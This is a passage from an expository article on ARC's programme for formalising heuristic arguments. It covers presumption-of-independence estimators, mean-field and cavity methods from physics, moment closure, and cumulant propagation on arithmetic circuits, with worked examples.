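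The rule also applies only when we know nothing about how the events are related. Suppose we know how each pair among three bits is related and want the probability that all three equal 1. We no longer have a reason to multiply the three separate probabilities, and the rule provides no other method. Christiano and colleagues think that extending the presumption coherently to such cases is the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments that doesn't arise in formalising proofs.

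The presumption of independence can give terrible results when an estimator applies it without any arguments. If the estimator treats "for every n" as a very long series of ANDs and multiplies the probabilities, it assigns a probability of 0 to almost every such statement, including the true statement that n(n + 1) is even for every n. The estimator needs arguments to correct this. The list of properties does not require every argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even an ideal estimator would sometimes fail that requirement.

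### Unpredictable errors

According to ARC, linearity and respect for proofs have held up over time, but some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for another property to rule these out. They started from the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises probabilities in light of evidence. Someone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

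Let Y again be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120. The estimate starts at 90, becomes 90.5 after a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, and ends at the true value, 78. Before the estimator receives the first proof, the digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the new estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5. The ten possible estimates average 90, which is the current estimate.

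The same holds for partial information. Suppose an argument shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The digit must then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, which average 6.5, so the estimate rises to 92. Learning the exact digit would change the estimate to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which average 92. The digit is 5, so the estimate falls to 90.5, but no one could have predicted that fall from the partial argument.

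Iterated estimation states this in general. For every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π′ and Π, with Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The model for it is the law of iterated expectations in probability theory,

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′],

where H is more detailed information than H′. This law holds because if we divide a group into subgroups and average the subgroups' averages, weighted by size, we get the average of the whole group. To get iterated estimation, we replace expected values with estimates and information with sets of arguments. When Π′ and Π are the same set, linearity turns the property into G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0, so the estimator puts its own error at zero.

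The midpoint rule gives all the right numbers for the sum of digits, because the middle of the range happens to equal the average. But it violates iterated estimation. Given a proof Π that Y lies between 0 and 180, it estimates Y at 90. That proof gives no bounds on the expression G(Y | Π), so the rule estimates this expression at 0 instead of 90.

### Error orthogonality

Iterated estimation doesn't rule out all predictable errors. An estimator could overreact to the digit of √101 by changing its estimate of Y twice as much as it should. A 5 would raise the estimate to 91 and a 0 would lower it to 81. The ten possible estimates would still average 90. But anyone who knew the digit could predict the direction of the error, because the estimate would be too high after a high digit and too low after a low one.

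In probability theory, the projection law rules out errors of this kind:

E[(Y − E[Y | H]) × E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

Once we know H, E[X | H] is a fixed number, and the error Y − E[Y | H] averages zero. Their product therefore averages zero for every H, so it also averages zero given only the less detailed information H′. The law's name comes from geometry. E[Y | H] is the projection of Y onto the quantities that H determines, and the error is orthogonal (at right angles) to all of them.

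The corresponding property for estimators is error orthogonality. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If the left side were not zero, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to G(Y | Π) would produce a better estimate of Y. Let X be the digit of √101, with Π and Π₁ both containing only the proof of its value and Π₂ empty. The product of error and digit, averaged over the ten possible digits, is 0 for the estimator that adjusts correctly and −8.25 for the one that adjusts too much.

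Setting X = 1 in the projection law gives the law of iterated expectations. Error orthogonality does not imply iterated estimation so easily, because G(1 | Π₁), though always equal to 1, is an expression rather than a written constant. An estimator need not simplify it inside a product, just as it need not simplify 2 · 2.

The condition that Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂ is necessary. Suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, but Π₂ contains the proof that the digit is 5. The outer estimate of Y is then 90.5, while the inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for the digit. The result is

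(90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25.

This isn't a fault in the estimator, because the outer estimate uses an argument that the inner one didn't have, and that argument reveals the inner error. If instead only Π₁ contains the proof, the result is 8.25, the variance of a random digit, because the digit helps predict how far Y is from 90.

Neyman proposes a related property, pulling out known factors. If Π contains Π′, then

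G(G(X | Π′) × Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) × G(Y | Π).

An estimate based on arguments the estimator already has should thus act like a known constant.

### Properties about the estimator's own output

These three properties all concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so an estimator could satisfy them by using special rules for those cases. For example, it could check whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains the current arguments Π′, and if so return G(Y | Π′). It would then satisfy iterated estimation without its other estimates being any more reasonable.

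Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from the estimator's general behaviour. They compare the estimator to a proof verifier given the statement "if this verifier accepts the proof π of x, then x is true". This statement has a proof for each x and π. If the verifier accepts π, π proves x, and if it doesn't, a record of its calculation proves that it doesn't. The verifier should check such a proof in the ordinary way and not accept it because of the statement's form.

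It is unclear whether the trick would work for an estimator that also had to respect proofs. Π′ might contain a proof about the value of G(Y | Π), and a rule based only on the form of the expression would not use that proof. It is an open question whether the new properties add any real constraint beyond linearity and respect for proofs.

The properties are also of little help in designing an estimator. Linearity constrains the estimates for simple inputs. If an estimator gives 4.5 for each of two digits, it must give 9 for their sum. But even the simplest equation from iterated estimation involves an expression that contains the estimator's entire code. Until we have written that code, we can hardly use the equation to decide what the estimator should do with an ordinary sum or product.

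Christiano and colleagues therefore tried accuracy properties, which replace the outer estimate with a true average over a chosen distribution of expressions. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute and that they had no satisfactory formal version of the principle.

### A test with held-out arguments

An estimator could have all these properties and still reject arguments that mathematicians find convincing. Christiano and colleagues therefore also proposed testing candidates on examples. Each example consists of a quantity X, an informal heuristic argument about it, and the value μ that the argument leads to. X might be the number of twin primes below 2^256, for instance. To pass, an estimator must allow some formal version π of the argument such that

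G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

Writing π may take a lot of work, but it should be straightforward for anyone who understands the informal argument. The other arguments in Π can be anything, including arguments designed to mislead.

Suppose π shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k unbiased and apparently unrelated bits are all 1. The estimate should then be about 2^(−k). If a second argument proves that two of these bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double. Because that argument is valid, the circuit is a good example for the test only if π already includes the argument.

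Nobody has defined a spurious argument, so the test uses only examples for which a large revision would astonish experts. Any argument that greatly changed the expected number of twin primes would be a major development in number theory, so such an argument is probably spurious. How close to μ the estimate must stay depends on the example. It is easy to find valid arguments that change the estimated probability of an all-zero output from SHA-256 by about 2^(−256), but a change of 2^(−128) would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

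An estimator could pass any finite list of examples if its designers wrote the answers into it. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large collection of examples private and test candidates on it. They also suggested looking for an estimator too simple to have the answers built in.

One natural extension of Cramér's random model would fail because it can support almost any conclusion. Given a proof that the primes have some property, the estimator would treat them as a random set with that property. Mathematicians seem to have corrected the model for small divisors in this way. But consider this property of a set of whole numbers: "either it has no twin pairs between 1,000 and 2,000, or it agrees exactly with the primes up to 10,000." The primes have this property because they satisfy the second half. In Cramér's model, both halves are unlikely, but the second is vastly less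 likely. A random set with the property therefore almost certainly has no twin pairs between 1,000 and 2,000, whereas the primes have several, starting with 1,019 and 1,021.

Mathematicians would reject this argument at once, but it is hard to write down a rule that rejects it and still accepts the correction for small divisors. Most simple ways of formalising heuristic arguments leave such decisions to human judgement. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues believed that every existing estimator precise enough to work without human judgement would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

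## How do mean-field methods compute with presumed independence?

Physicists and statisticians have long used algorithms that presume independence and need no human judgement once they are running. Each handles one kind of system, and its designer decides in advance which relationships to track and which to ignore. Many are versions of the mean-field approximation, which replaces interacting variables with independent ones, each responding to the average of the others.

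### Colliding molecules

To calculate how a gas evolves, we need the rate at which molecules with velocity v meet molecules with velocity v₁. Finding it exactly would mean following every earlier collision. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann instead assumed that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, which physicists call molecular chaos. If n(v) is the density of molecules with velocity v at some place, the density of colliding pairs is proportional to n(v)n(v₁). Boltzmann's equation uses products of this kind to add the molecules that collisions knock into velocity v and subtract those they knock out of it. A single function of position and velocity thus replaces a joint distribution over all the molecules.

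Boltzmann's equation presumes independence only for molecules that are about to collide, because a collision makes their velocities correlated. If we reversed every velocity, the molecules would retrace their paths, and those approaching each other would be the ones that had already collided. The gas would unmix, while Boltzmann's equation would predict further mixing. If we learned that someone had reversed the velocities, we would have a good argument for dropping the presumption.

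In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation holds for a dilute gas of hard spheres, but only for a very short time. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024) extends this result to any period over which the equation has a well-behaved solution. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), Deng, Hani and Ma prove the same for a periodic box. They start with N spheres of diameter ε that are independent except that they can't overlap. In three dimensions, they let ε shrink while keeping Nε² fixed, so each sphere keeps colliding at about the same rate although the spheres fill less and less of the space. Two spheres about to collide are then rarely linked by earlier collisions, even through other spheres. In the limit, the joint density of any fixed number of spheres is the product of their separate densities.

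The theorem is of little use for a gas of realistic size, because it applies only when the time, in suitable units, is much smaller than √(ln |ln ε|), which is only about 1.8 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰.

### Fifteen balls on a billiard table

Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to a frictionless table measuring 1 metre by 2 metres. They place 15 perfectly elastic balls, each 2 centimetres across, at random on the left half, moving at 1 metre per second in random directions. They ask how likely it is that most of the balls are on the left half after 20 seconds.

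Each ball has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so the state of the table is 60 numbers. If we divided each number's range into 100 parts, we would have to track 10¹²⁰ cells. Christiano and colleagues presume that different balls are independent, but keep the dependence between each ball's position and velocity. Since all the balls start with the same distribution, Christiano and colleagues need only one distribution over four numbers, or 10⁸ cells.

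They update this distribution in short time steps. Between collisions, a ball moves in a straight line and bounces off the walls. To find how often a ball in a given state collides, they add up the probabilities of all the states in which a second ball would be touching it, weighted by how fast the two are approaching, and multiply by 14, the number of other balls. The same sum gives the distribution of the ball's velocity after the collision. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of balls, so the method would also work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

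The estimated probability that a given ball is on the left approaches 1/2 exponentially fast and is extremely close to it by 20 seconds. If we presume independence again, we get a probability of about 50% that most of the balls are on the left.

But suppose all 15 balls start out moving almost parallel to the table's short side, in separate lanes. They never collide, and they stay on the left for a long time. A ball stays there for t seconds only if its sideways speed is at most about 1/t, which has a probability of order 1/t. For all 15 balls, the probability is of order t⁻¹⁵. This eventually exceeds any quantity that shrinks exponentially with t, so for large t these starting conditions account for most of the true bias towards the left.

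The approximation misses this case because it gives every pair of balls a new, independent chance of colliding at each moment. Under that assumption, a ball moving straight up and down would collide with another about once every three seconds, so its chance of avoiding them all would fall exponentially. The distribution for a single ball cannot represent the fact that the other 14 are moving the same way.

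At 20 seconds the omission hardly matters, because the chance of such a start is below 10⁻²². The estimate of 50% is good, but the estimate of how far the true probability is from 50% eventually becomes wrong by an enormous factor. Christiano and colleagues add that this kind of estimate would fail completely for a physical system that gave rise to complex life. Proving such an estimate accurate would therefore require proving that life is rare in the system.

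### The Ising model

The Ising model represents a magnet as a lattice of spins, each equal to +1 or −1. Its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, J is the strength of their interaction and h is an external magnetic field. A configuration has probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β = 1/(k_B T), T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. When J is positive, neighbours tend to agree.

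If we knew the values of a spin's neighbours, the spin would feel a total field B equal to J times their sum, plus h. Its two values would have weights e^(βB) and e^(−βB), so its average would be

(e^(βB) − e^(−βB)) / (e^(βB) + e^(−βB)) = tanh(βB).

We don't know the neighbours' values, so we replace each by the average m of all the spins. With z neighbours, B becomes Jzm + h. The spin we started with is no different from the rest, so its average must also be m:

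m = tanh(β(Jzm + h)).

A textbook on LibreTexts traces this method to Pierre Weiss in 1907. We can see where it presumes independence by writing each spin sᵢ as its mean m plus a deviation dᵢ. Then sᵢsⱼ = m² + m(dᵢ + dⱼ) + dᵢdⱼ, and the method drops the last term, whose average is the covariance of the two spins.

The square lattice has z = 4. With no external field and temperature measured in units of J/k_B, the equation at T = 3 is m = tanh(4m/3). Starting from m = 1 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, we get 0.870, 0.821, 0.799 and so on, settling at 0.776. The equation therefore describes a strongly magnetised material, but Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 shows that the lattice has no magnetisation at this temperature.

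The mean-field equation has a nonzero solution whenever the slope of its right-hand side at m = 0, which is βJz, exceeds 1. The predicted critical temperature, below which the material becomes magnetic, is therefore T = z = 4, while the exact value is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269. The approximation is much better well below that temperature. At T = 2 it gives a magnetisation of 0.958, compared with the exact 0.911.

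Near the critical temperature, neighbouring spins align in large patches, which a single average can't represent. The exact magnetisation of the square lattice vanishes like the 1/8 power of the distance from the critical temperature, while the mean-field equation gives the 1/2 power. In more than four dimensions the 1/2 power is correct, although the mean-field critical temperature is still too high.

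The mean-field equation becomes exact as the number of spins grows if every spin interacts weakly with every other. In the Curie–Weiss model, each of N spins interacts with all the rest with strength J/N, so the interactions exert a field on each spin of about J times the average of all N spins. Away from the critical temperature, that average typically fluctuates by only about 1/√N, so replacing it with a constant introduces little error.

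### Removing a spin's influence on itself

Weak interactions aren't always enough to make the mean-field approximation accurate. If two spins interact only with each other and there is no external field, each averages zero at every temperature by symmetry. But the mean-field equation m = tanh(βJm) has a nonzero solution below T = 1, in which each spin keeps the other magnetised. This happens because the equation treats the second spin's response to the first as an outside influence on the first.

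In a spin glass, a magnet whose interactions have random signs, this feedback matters even when there are many spins. In the standard model, every pair i, j has a random coupling Jᵢⱼ with mean 0 and standard deviation J/√N. In 1977 David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer corrected the mean-field equations by subtracting a term named after Onsager, the reaction term:

mᵢ = tanh(β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ − βmᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²))).

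Spin i adds Jᵢⱼmᵢ to the field on spin j. Spin j's average changes by β(1 − mⱼ²) times this amount, and that change affects spin i in turn through the same coupling Jᵢⱼ. Multiplying these factors gives the amount to subtract for each j. In the Curie–Weiss model, each of these N terms is of order 1/N², so their sum is negligible for large N, but in the spin glass each is of order 1/N and the sum doesn't vanish.

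The reaction term changes the predicted temperature at which the spins begin to freeze. For small averages, the equations have a nonzero solution when 1 = βλ − β²J², where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of couplings, is about 2J. This gives T = 1, the correct value. Without the reaction term, the condition is 1 = βλ, and the predicted temperature is twice as high.

The cavity method avoids the feedback from the start. To find the influence of spin k on spin i, it first removes i and calculates the field g that k would feel from its other neighbours. The influence passed to i is then

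u = (1/β) artanh(tanh(βJ) tanh(βg)).

The field on i is h plus the sum of these influences. Computer scientists call the same procedure belief propagation, or the sum-product algorithm, and call the influences messages.

Belief propagation is exact on a tree, a graph without loops. Removing a spin from a tree leaves its neighbours in separate pieces, so they really are independent. For the same reason, the gate-by-gate estimate is exact for a circuit in which each input and gate feeds only one other gate. In the circuit (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3), the shared input z1 creates a loop.

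We can still use the equations as an approximation on a graph with loops. For small fields, u is approximately g × tanh(βJ), and each spin receives z − 1 messages before passing one on. The predicted critical temperature therefore satisfies (z − 1) tanh(βJ) = 1.

| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field | Belief propagation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.885 | 2.269 |
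| Triangular | 6 | 6 | 4.933 | 3.641 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.933 | 4.512 |

Belief propagation is exact on the chain because the chain is a tree. The triangular and cubic lattices have the same number of neighbours per spin, so each method gives the same answer for both. Belief propagation's answer is less accurate for the triangular lattice, where a spin's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

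### Random satisfiability

A random 3-SAT formula has N true-or-false variables and M randomly chosen clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions such as "z1 is true" or "z7 is false". A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. Each assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2^N (7/8)^M. If we presume that different assignments succeed or fail independently, a solution should almost certainly exist when M/N is below ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The presumption is badly wrong, because similar assignments satisfy mostly the same clauses. Solutions come in groups, and many formulas have none even though the expected number is large.

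Mézard and Zecchina used the cavity method in *The random K-satisfiability problem* (2002) to obtain a threshold of 4.267. They represented the problem as a graph linking each clause to its variables. Short loops are rare in this graph, and a typical loop has length of order ln N. Once we remove a clause, its three variables are usually far apart, so we can treat them as independent if correlations die out with distance.

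Mézard and Zecchina found that this condition fails when M/N is above 3.921. The solutions then form exponentially many separate clusters, and even distant variables are correlated because their values depend on the cluster. Within a single cluster, correlations should still fade with distance. Mézard and Zecchina therefore replaced each message with a survey, the distribution of that message over the clusters. For 3-SAT, a survey is a single number, the fraction of clusters in which the clause's other two conditions fail, so that the clause forces the variable to take a particular value.

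For one formula with 10,000 variables and 42,000 clauses, they estimated about e³⁴ clusters of solutions. They also predicted that a simple local search would get stuck with about 44 clauses unsatisfied, and in repeated runs it got stuck with about 48 unsatisfied.

The surveys also help to find solutions. Mézard and Zecchina fixed the variable with the strongest bias, simplified the formula, recalculated the surveys and repeated the process. At M/N = 4.2, a single run typically found a solution in problems with up to 100,000 variables. *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* notes that other local methods typically fail this close to the threshold, and that the reasons for the algorithm's success were not fully understood.

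Mézard and Zecchina say that their method is not rigorous, but they point out that exact calculations had confirmed its predictions for XORSAT, a related problem. In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the cavity method gives the correct satisfiability threshold when each clause has enough conditions.

### Cutting off an infinite chain of equations

The methods so far mostly track averages or single-variable distributions. Moment closure also tracks variances and sometimes higher moments, which are averages of powers and products. Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014), in *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics*, tested it on a model of a cell that makes a protein in random bursts, averaging 20 molecules each. The molecules combine in pairs, which removes them from the count n. If k is the rate of bursts, in suitable units, the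 average count changes at the rate

20k − 2E[n²] + 2E[n].

To use this we need E[n²], but the equation for E[n²] involves E[n³], and so on without end. Boltzmann's problem has the same form, because the density of single molecules depends on the density of pairs, which depends on the density of triples.

Setting E[n²] equal to E[n]² would end the chain at once by ignoring the variance. A common alternative is to keep the mean μ and variance V but set the third cumulant, the average of (n − μ)³, to zero. (For several variables, one does the same with joint cumulants, which extend covariance to larger groups.) Then E[n³] = μ³ + 3μV, and two equations suffice:

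dμ/dt = 20k + 2μ − 2μ² − 2V

dV/dt = 780k + 4μ(μ − 1) + 8(1 − μ)V.

The number 780 is the average squared size of a burst.

The real process settles into a steady state for every k, but the two equations have a stable steady state with positive mean and variance only if k is above about 70. Even then, some starting points lead to infinite values until k reaches about 85. At k = 85, the true average is about 26 molecules, and many proteins have fewer copies than that in a cell.

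Keeping more cumulants makes the estimates more accurate where they work but narrows the range in which they work. Closures that keep two, three, four and five cumulants work only when the true average exceeds about 26, 31, 61 and 75 molecules, respectively. With three cumulants and k = 20, the equations converge to a negative variance. Schnoerr and colleagues conclude that users should compare closures of different orders before trusting any of them.

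Such results are possible because the method never checks whether any probability distribution has the moments it calculates. *Unit-Circle Moment Closure* (2026) relates this to the classical moment problem of determining when a finite list of moments can come from a nonnegative density. Other closures assume a family of distributions. For example, the Poisson closure in *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (2016) sets the cumulants of each variable equal to its mean and all joint cumulants to zero. Assuming a family helps only if the true distribution is close to it.

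*Moment Closure* (Kuehn, 2015) reports that comparisons with simulations have repeatedly shown these methods to be efficient, but that rigorous justifications are relatively rare and usually cover only specific systems. The methods are again easiest to justify for large systems with many weak interactions. *Checking the validity of truncating the cumulant hierarchy description* (2013) notes that in one kind of infinite array, the joint cumulants of different members remain negligible if they start at zero, but that this is not guaranteed for small arrays.

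## How does cumulant propagation work?

Moment closure keeps a fixed set of averages for one kind of system and sets the rest to zero. Cumulant propagation extends this method to any circuit that adds and multiplies, and the arguments it is given determine what it keeps. Christiano and colleagues described it in 2022 as a concrete example of what a heuristic argument could look like. Although they did not think it was the right estimator, it has all but one of the properties they wanted.

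An arithmetic circuit is a sequence of nodes that hold real numbers. Each node is an input, a constant, the sum of two earlier nodes or the product of two earlier nodes. The inputs z1, z2 and so on are independent standard Gaussians, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We want the expected value of the last node. That node is a polynomial in the inputs, so we could expand it and average each term, but the expansion can be too long to write out. For example, the product of 50 sums of two inputs, (z1 + z2)(z3 + z4) and so on, takes only 99 sum and product nodes but expands to 2⁵⁰ terms.

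### Means and covariances

The simplest version, mean propagation, goes through the nodes in order and estimates only their means. An input gets 0 and a constant gets its own value. A sum gets the sum of the two means, which introduces no new error. A product gets the product of the two means, which presumes that the two factors are independent.

In the circuit (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. The product expands to z1 + z2 + z1z2 + z2². The first three terms average 0, but z2² averages 1, so the true mean is 1. Mean propagation gets this wrong because both factors contain z2, so they aren't independent. It makes the same error on z2² alone, estimating its mean as 0.

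Covariance propagation also estimates the variance of each node and the covariance of each pair. Sums are again easy. For nodes X and Y and any other node W,

Cov(X + Y, W) = Cov(X, W) + Cov(Y, W)

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + 2 Cov(X, Y) + Var(Y).

For products, the rules are

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Cov(XY, W) = E[X] Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] Cov(X, W)

Var(XY) = Var(X) Var(Y) + Cov(X, Y)² + E[X]² Var(Y) + E[Y]² Var(X) + 2 E[X] E[Y] Cov(X, Y).

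In (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), the factors have a covariance of 1, because each contains z2 and z2 has variance 1. The estimate is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

The product rule for the mean is exact, but the other two are not. If we write each node as its mean plus a deviation and multiply out Cov(XY, W), we get the two terms above plus the average product of the three deviations, which is the third joint cumulant of X, Y and W. Christiano and colleagues remove this extra term by assuming the three nodes are jointly Gaussian. Reversing the signs of all the deviations leaves a joint Gaussian distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of their product, so the product must average 0. For this rule, assuming joint normality has the same effect as setting the third cumulant to zero. The variance rule also drops a fourth-order cumulant, which is zero for Gaussians too.

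They give two reasons for assuming that the nodes are jointly Gaussian. First, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances. Second, if the nodes aren't jointly Gaussian, we don't know whether this will raise or lower the answer.

### Joint cumulants

To track relationships among more than two nodes, we need joint cumulants. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele studied cumulants as early as 1889, under the name "half-invariants". We can define them using partitions, which are ways of dividing the variables into separate groups. If we multiply the joint cumulants κ of the groups in each partition, then add up these products over all partitions, we get the expected product E[X₁X₂...Xₙ].

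A single variable has only one partition, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables have two:

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

This makes κ(X, Y) the covariance. Three variables have five:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

Each formula contains only one new cumulant, the one for the whole group, so we can solve for it. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) describes the covariance as what remains of E[XY] after predicting it as well as possible from the two means. In the same way, κ(X, Y, Z) is what remains of E[XYZ] after predicting it from the means and covariances.

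*Three lectures on free probability* (2012) explains that the same formula counts graphs. Expected products correspond to all the graphs on a set of points, and joint cumulants to the connected ones. For example, there are eight graphs on three labelled points. Four connect all three points, three connect only two, and one has no edges.

An equivalent definition shows how cumulants are related to independence. Take the function

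K(t₁, ..., tₙ) = ln E[exp(t₁X₁ + ... + tₙXₙ)],

differentiate it once with respect to each t, and set every t to 0. The result is κ(X₁, ..., Xₙ). Now suppose the variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other. The expectation is then a product of two factors, one for each group, and its logarithm is a sum of two terms. Neither term contains all the t's, so differentiating with respect to all of them gives 0. A joint cumulant is therefore zero whenever its variables split into two independent groups.

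The average product of deviations has this property for two or three variables, but not for four. *Weak measurement takes a simple form for cumulants* (2007) gives the example of a pair X, Y that is independent of another pair Z, W. The average product of the four deviations is then Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Z, W), which need not be zero. The fourth cumulant subtracts this product and the corresponding products for the other two ways of pairing the variables.

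Variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. For a standard Gaussian input z, the covariance of z and z² is zero because z³ averages 0, yet z completely determines z². We can detect this dependence with the cumulant κ(z, z, z²), which includes z twice and equals 2. Bounded variables X and Y are independent exactly when every cumulant that includes both of them and no other variable is zero, however many times each appears.

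Christiano and colleagues use this fact to generalise independence. They say that n variables have no n-way interaction if every cumulant that includes all of them, and no other variable, is zero. For two bounded variables, this is ordinary independence. Three variables with no three-way interaction can still be related in pairs, as *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) also points out. For example, three Gaussian nodes can all be correlated with one another and have no three-way interaction. Conversely, if X and Y are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z = XY, then every pair is independent but E[XYZ] = 1, which comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

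We now presume by default that there is no n-way interaction until we have an argument for one. For example, if we know every cumulant of four variables up to third order, we estimate E[XYZW] by adding the terms for 14 of the 15 partitions, omitting the one that puts all four variables in a single group. Christiano and colleagues think this is much better than ignoring the third cumulants and treating the variables as Gaussian, but they don't think it is the right guess in general. The entropy argument no longer supports it, because Gaussians are the only distributions whose cumulants are all zero beyond some order. Once we keep a nonzero third cumulant, no distribution has all higher cumulants equal to zero.

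### The rules for gates

Cumulant propagation needs a rule for each kind of node. The only nonzero cumulant of a constant is its mean, and the only nonzero cumulant of an input is its variance, κ(z, z) = 1. Let S be any list of other nodes, possibly empty and possibly with repetitions. For a sum, we have

κ(X + Y, S) = κ(X, S) + κ(Y, S).

For products, we can use a formula of Leonov and Shiryaev that McCullagh, in *Cumulants and Partition Lattices*, describes. To find κ(XY, S), treat X and Y as separate variables and consider all partitions of X, Y and the members of S. Keep a partition only if merging X's group with Y's would put everything into a single group. If X and Y already share a group, that group must contain everything. If they are in different groups, those must be the only two. This gives

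κ(XY, S) = κ(X, Y, S) + Σ κ(X, J) κ(Y, K),

where the sum runs over every way of dividing S into two parts J and K, either of which may be empty. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper has X in both factors of the sum, apparently a misprint.) When S is empty, the formula reduces to E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y). When S is a single node W, it gives the covariance rule, but with the third cumulant included.

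The algorithm always applies these rules to the latest node in a group, so it calculates each cumulant from cumulants of earlier nodes. Both rules are exact, so errors arise only because the algorithm substitutes zero for any cumulant it isn't tracking.

### The sixth power of an input

Suppose a circuit takes one standard normal input z and computes q = z × z, then r = q × q, then s = r × q, so the output is z⁶. The variance of z is 1 and its other cumulants are 0, so E[z⁶] is the number of ways to divide six copies of z into pairs, which is 5 × 3 × 1 = 15.

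Mean propagation gives 0. In covariance propagation, q has mean 0 × 0 + 1 = 1 and variance 1 × 1 + 1² = 2, both correct. The mean of r is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, also correct. The covariance of r and q is estimated as 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, but the true value is 12. The estimate for s is therefore 3 × 1 + 4 = 7.

The 15 pairings fall into three groups, depending on how they link the three copies of q. In one pairing, each z is paired with the other z in its own q. In six, the two z's in one q are paired with each other, and the other two copies of q are linked. The remaining eight link all three copies. Covariance propagation counts the first seven pairings but omits the last eight, which make up the third cumulant, κ(q, q, q) = 8.

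To calculate this third cumulant, the algorithm has to use a fourth cumulant. Leaving out terms that are zero because they contain κ(z), κ(q, z) or κ(z, z, z), the product rule gives

κ(q, z, z) = κ(z, z, z, z) + 2κ(z, z)² = 0 + 2 = 2

κ(q, q, z, z) = κ(q, z, z, z, z) + 4κ(q, z, z)κ(z, z) = 0 + 8 = 8

κ(q, q, q) = κ(q, q, z, z) = 8.

The one fifth-order cumulant here really is zero, so the algorithm loses nothing by dropping it.

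| Cumulants tracked | Estimate of E[z⁶] |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Up to second order, general product rule | 1 |
| Up to second order, Gaussian variance rule | 7 |
| Up to third order | 7 |
| Up to fourth order | 15 |

The two second-order estimates differ because the general rule expands only one q at a time. It turns the variance κ(q, q) into the third-order cumulant κ(q, z, z), which it replaces with zero. The variance rule given earlier expands both copies at once and gets the correct value, 2.

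If the circuit's polynomial has degree d, tracking every cumulant up to order d always gives the exact answer. Applying the product rule never raises the total degree of the nodes in a group, so the calculation needs no nonzero cumulant of order above d. But d can be large even for a small circuit, since squaring a number ten times in a row gives a polynomial of degree 1,024.

### Arguments as lists of cumulants

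An argument in this system is a list of groups of nodes whose joint cumulants the algorithm should track. When the lists contain only pairs, Christiano and colleagues call the method sparse covariance propagation. The algorithm combines several arguments by taking their union.

For example, the circuit C = (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3) becomes an arithmetic circuit if we replace each AND with multiplication. Its inputs are now fair bits, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, but the sum and product rules stay the same. Let a = z1 × z2 and b = z1 × z3. The argument that both inner gates read z1 becomes a list of three pairs: (z1, z1), (a, z1) and (b, a). The algorithm then calculates

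κ(a, z1) = κ(z1, z1) κ(z2) = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

κ(b, a) = κ(a, z1) κ(z3) = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16.

The estimate for C is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, the true probability. Without the list, it would be 1/16.

An argument may have no effect on the estimate until another argument supplies the cumulants it depends on. In the circuit for z⁶, suppose we always track the means and κ(z, z), which gives an estimate of 1. Adding an argument consisting of (q, z, z), (q, q) and (r, q) raises the estimate to 7. A second argument, consisting of (q, q, z, z), (q, q, q) and (r, q), leaves the estimate at 1 when used alone, because κ(q, q, z, z) depends on κ(q, z, z), which the algorithm would set to zero. Together, the two arguments give 15. Including the four means and κ(z, z), this requires tracking ten of the circuit's 69 cumulants of fourth order or lower.

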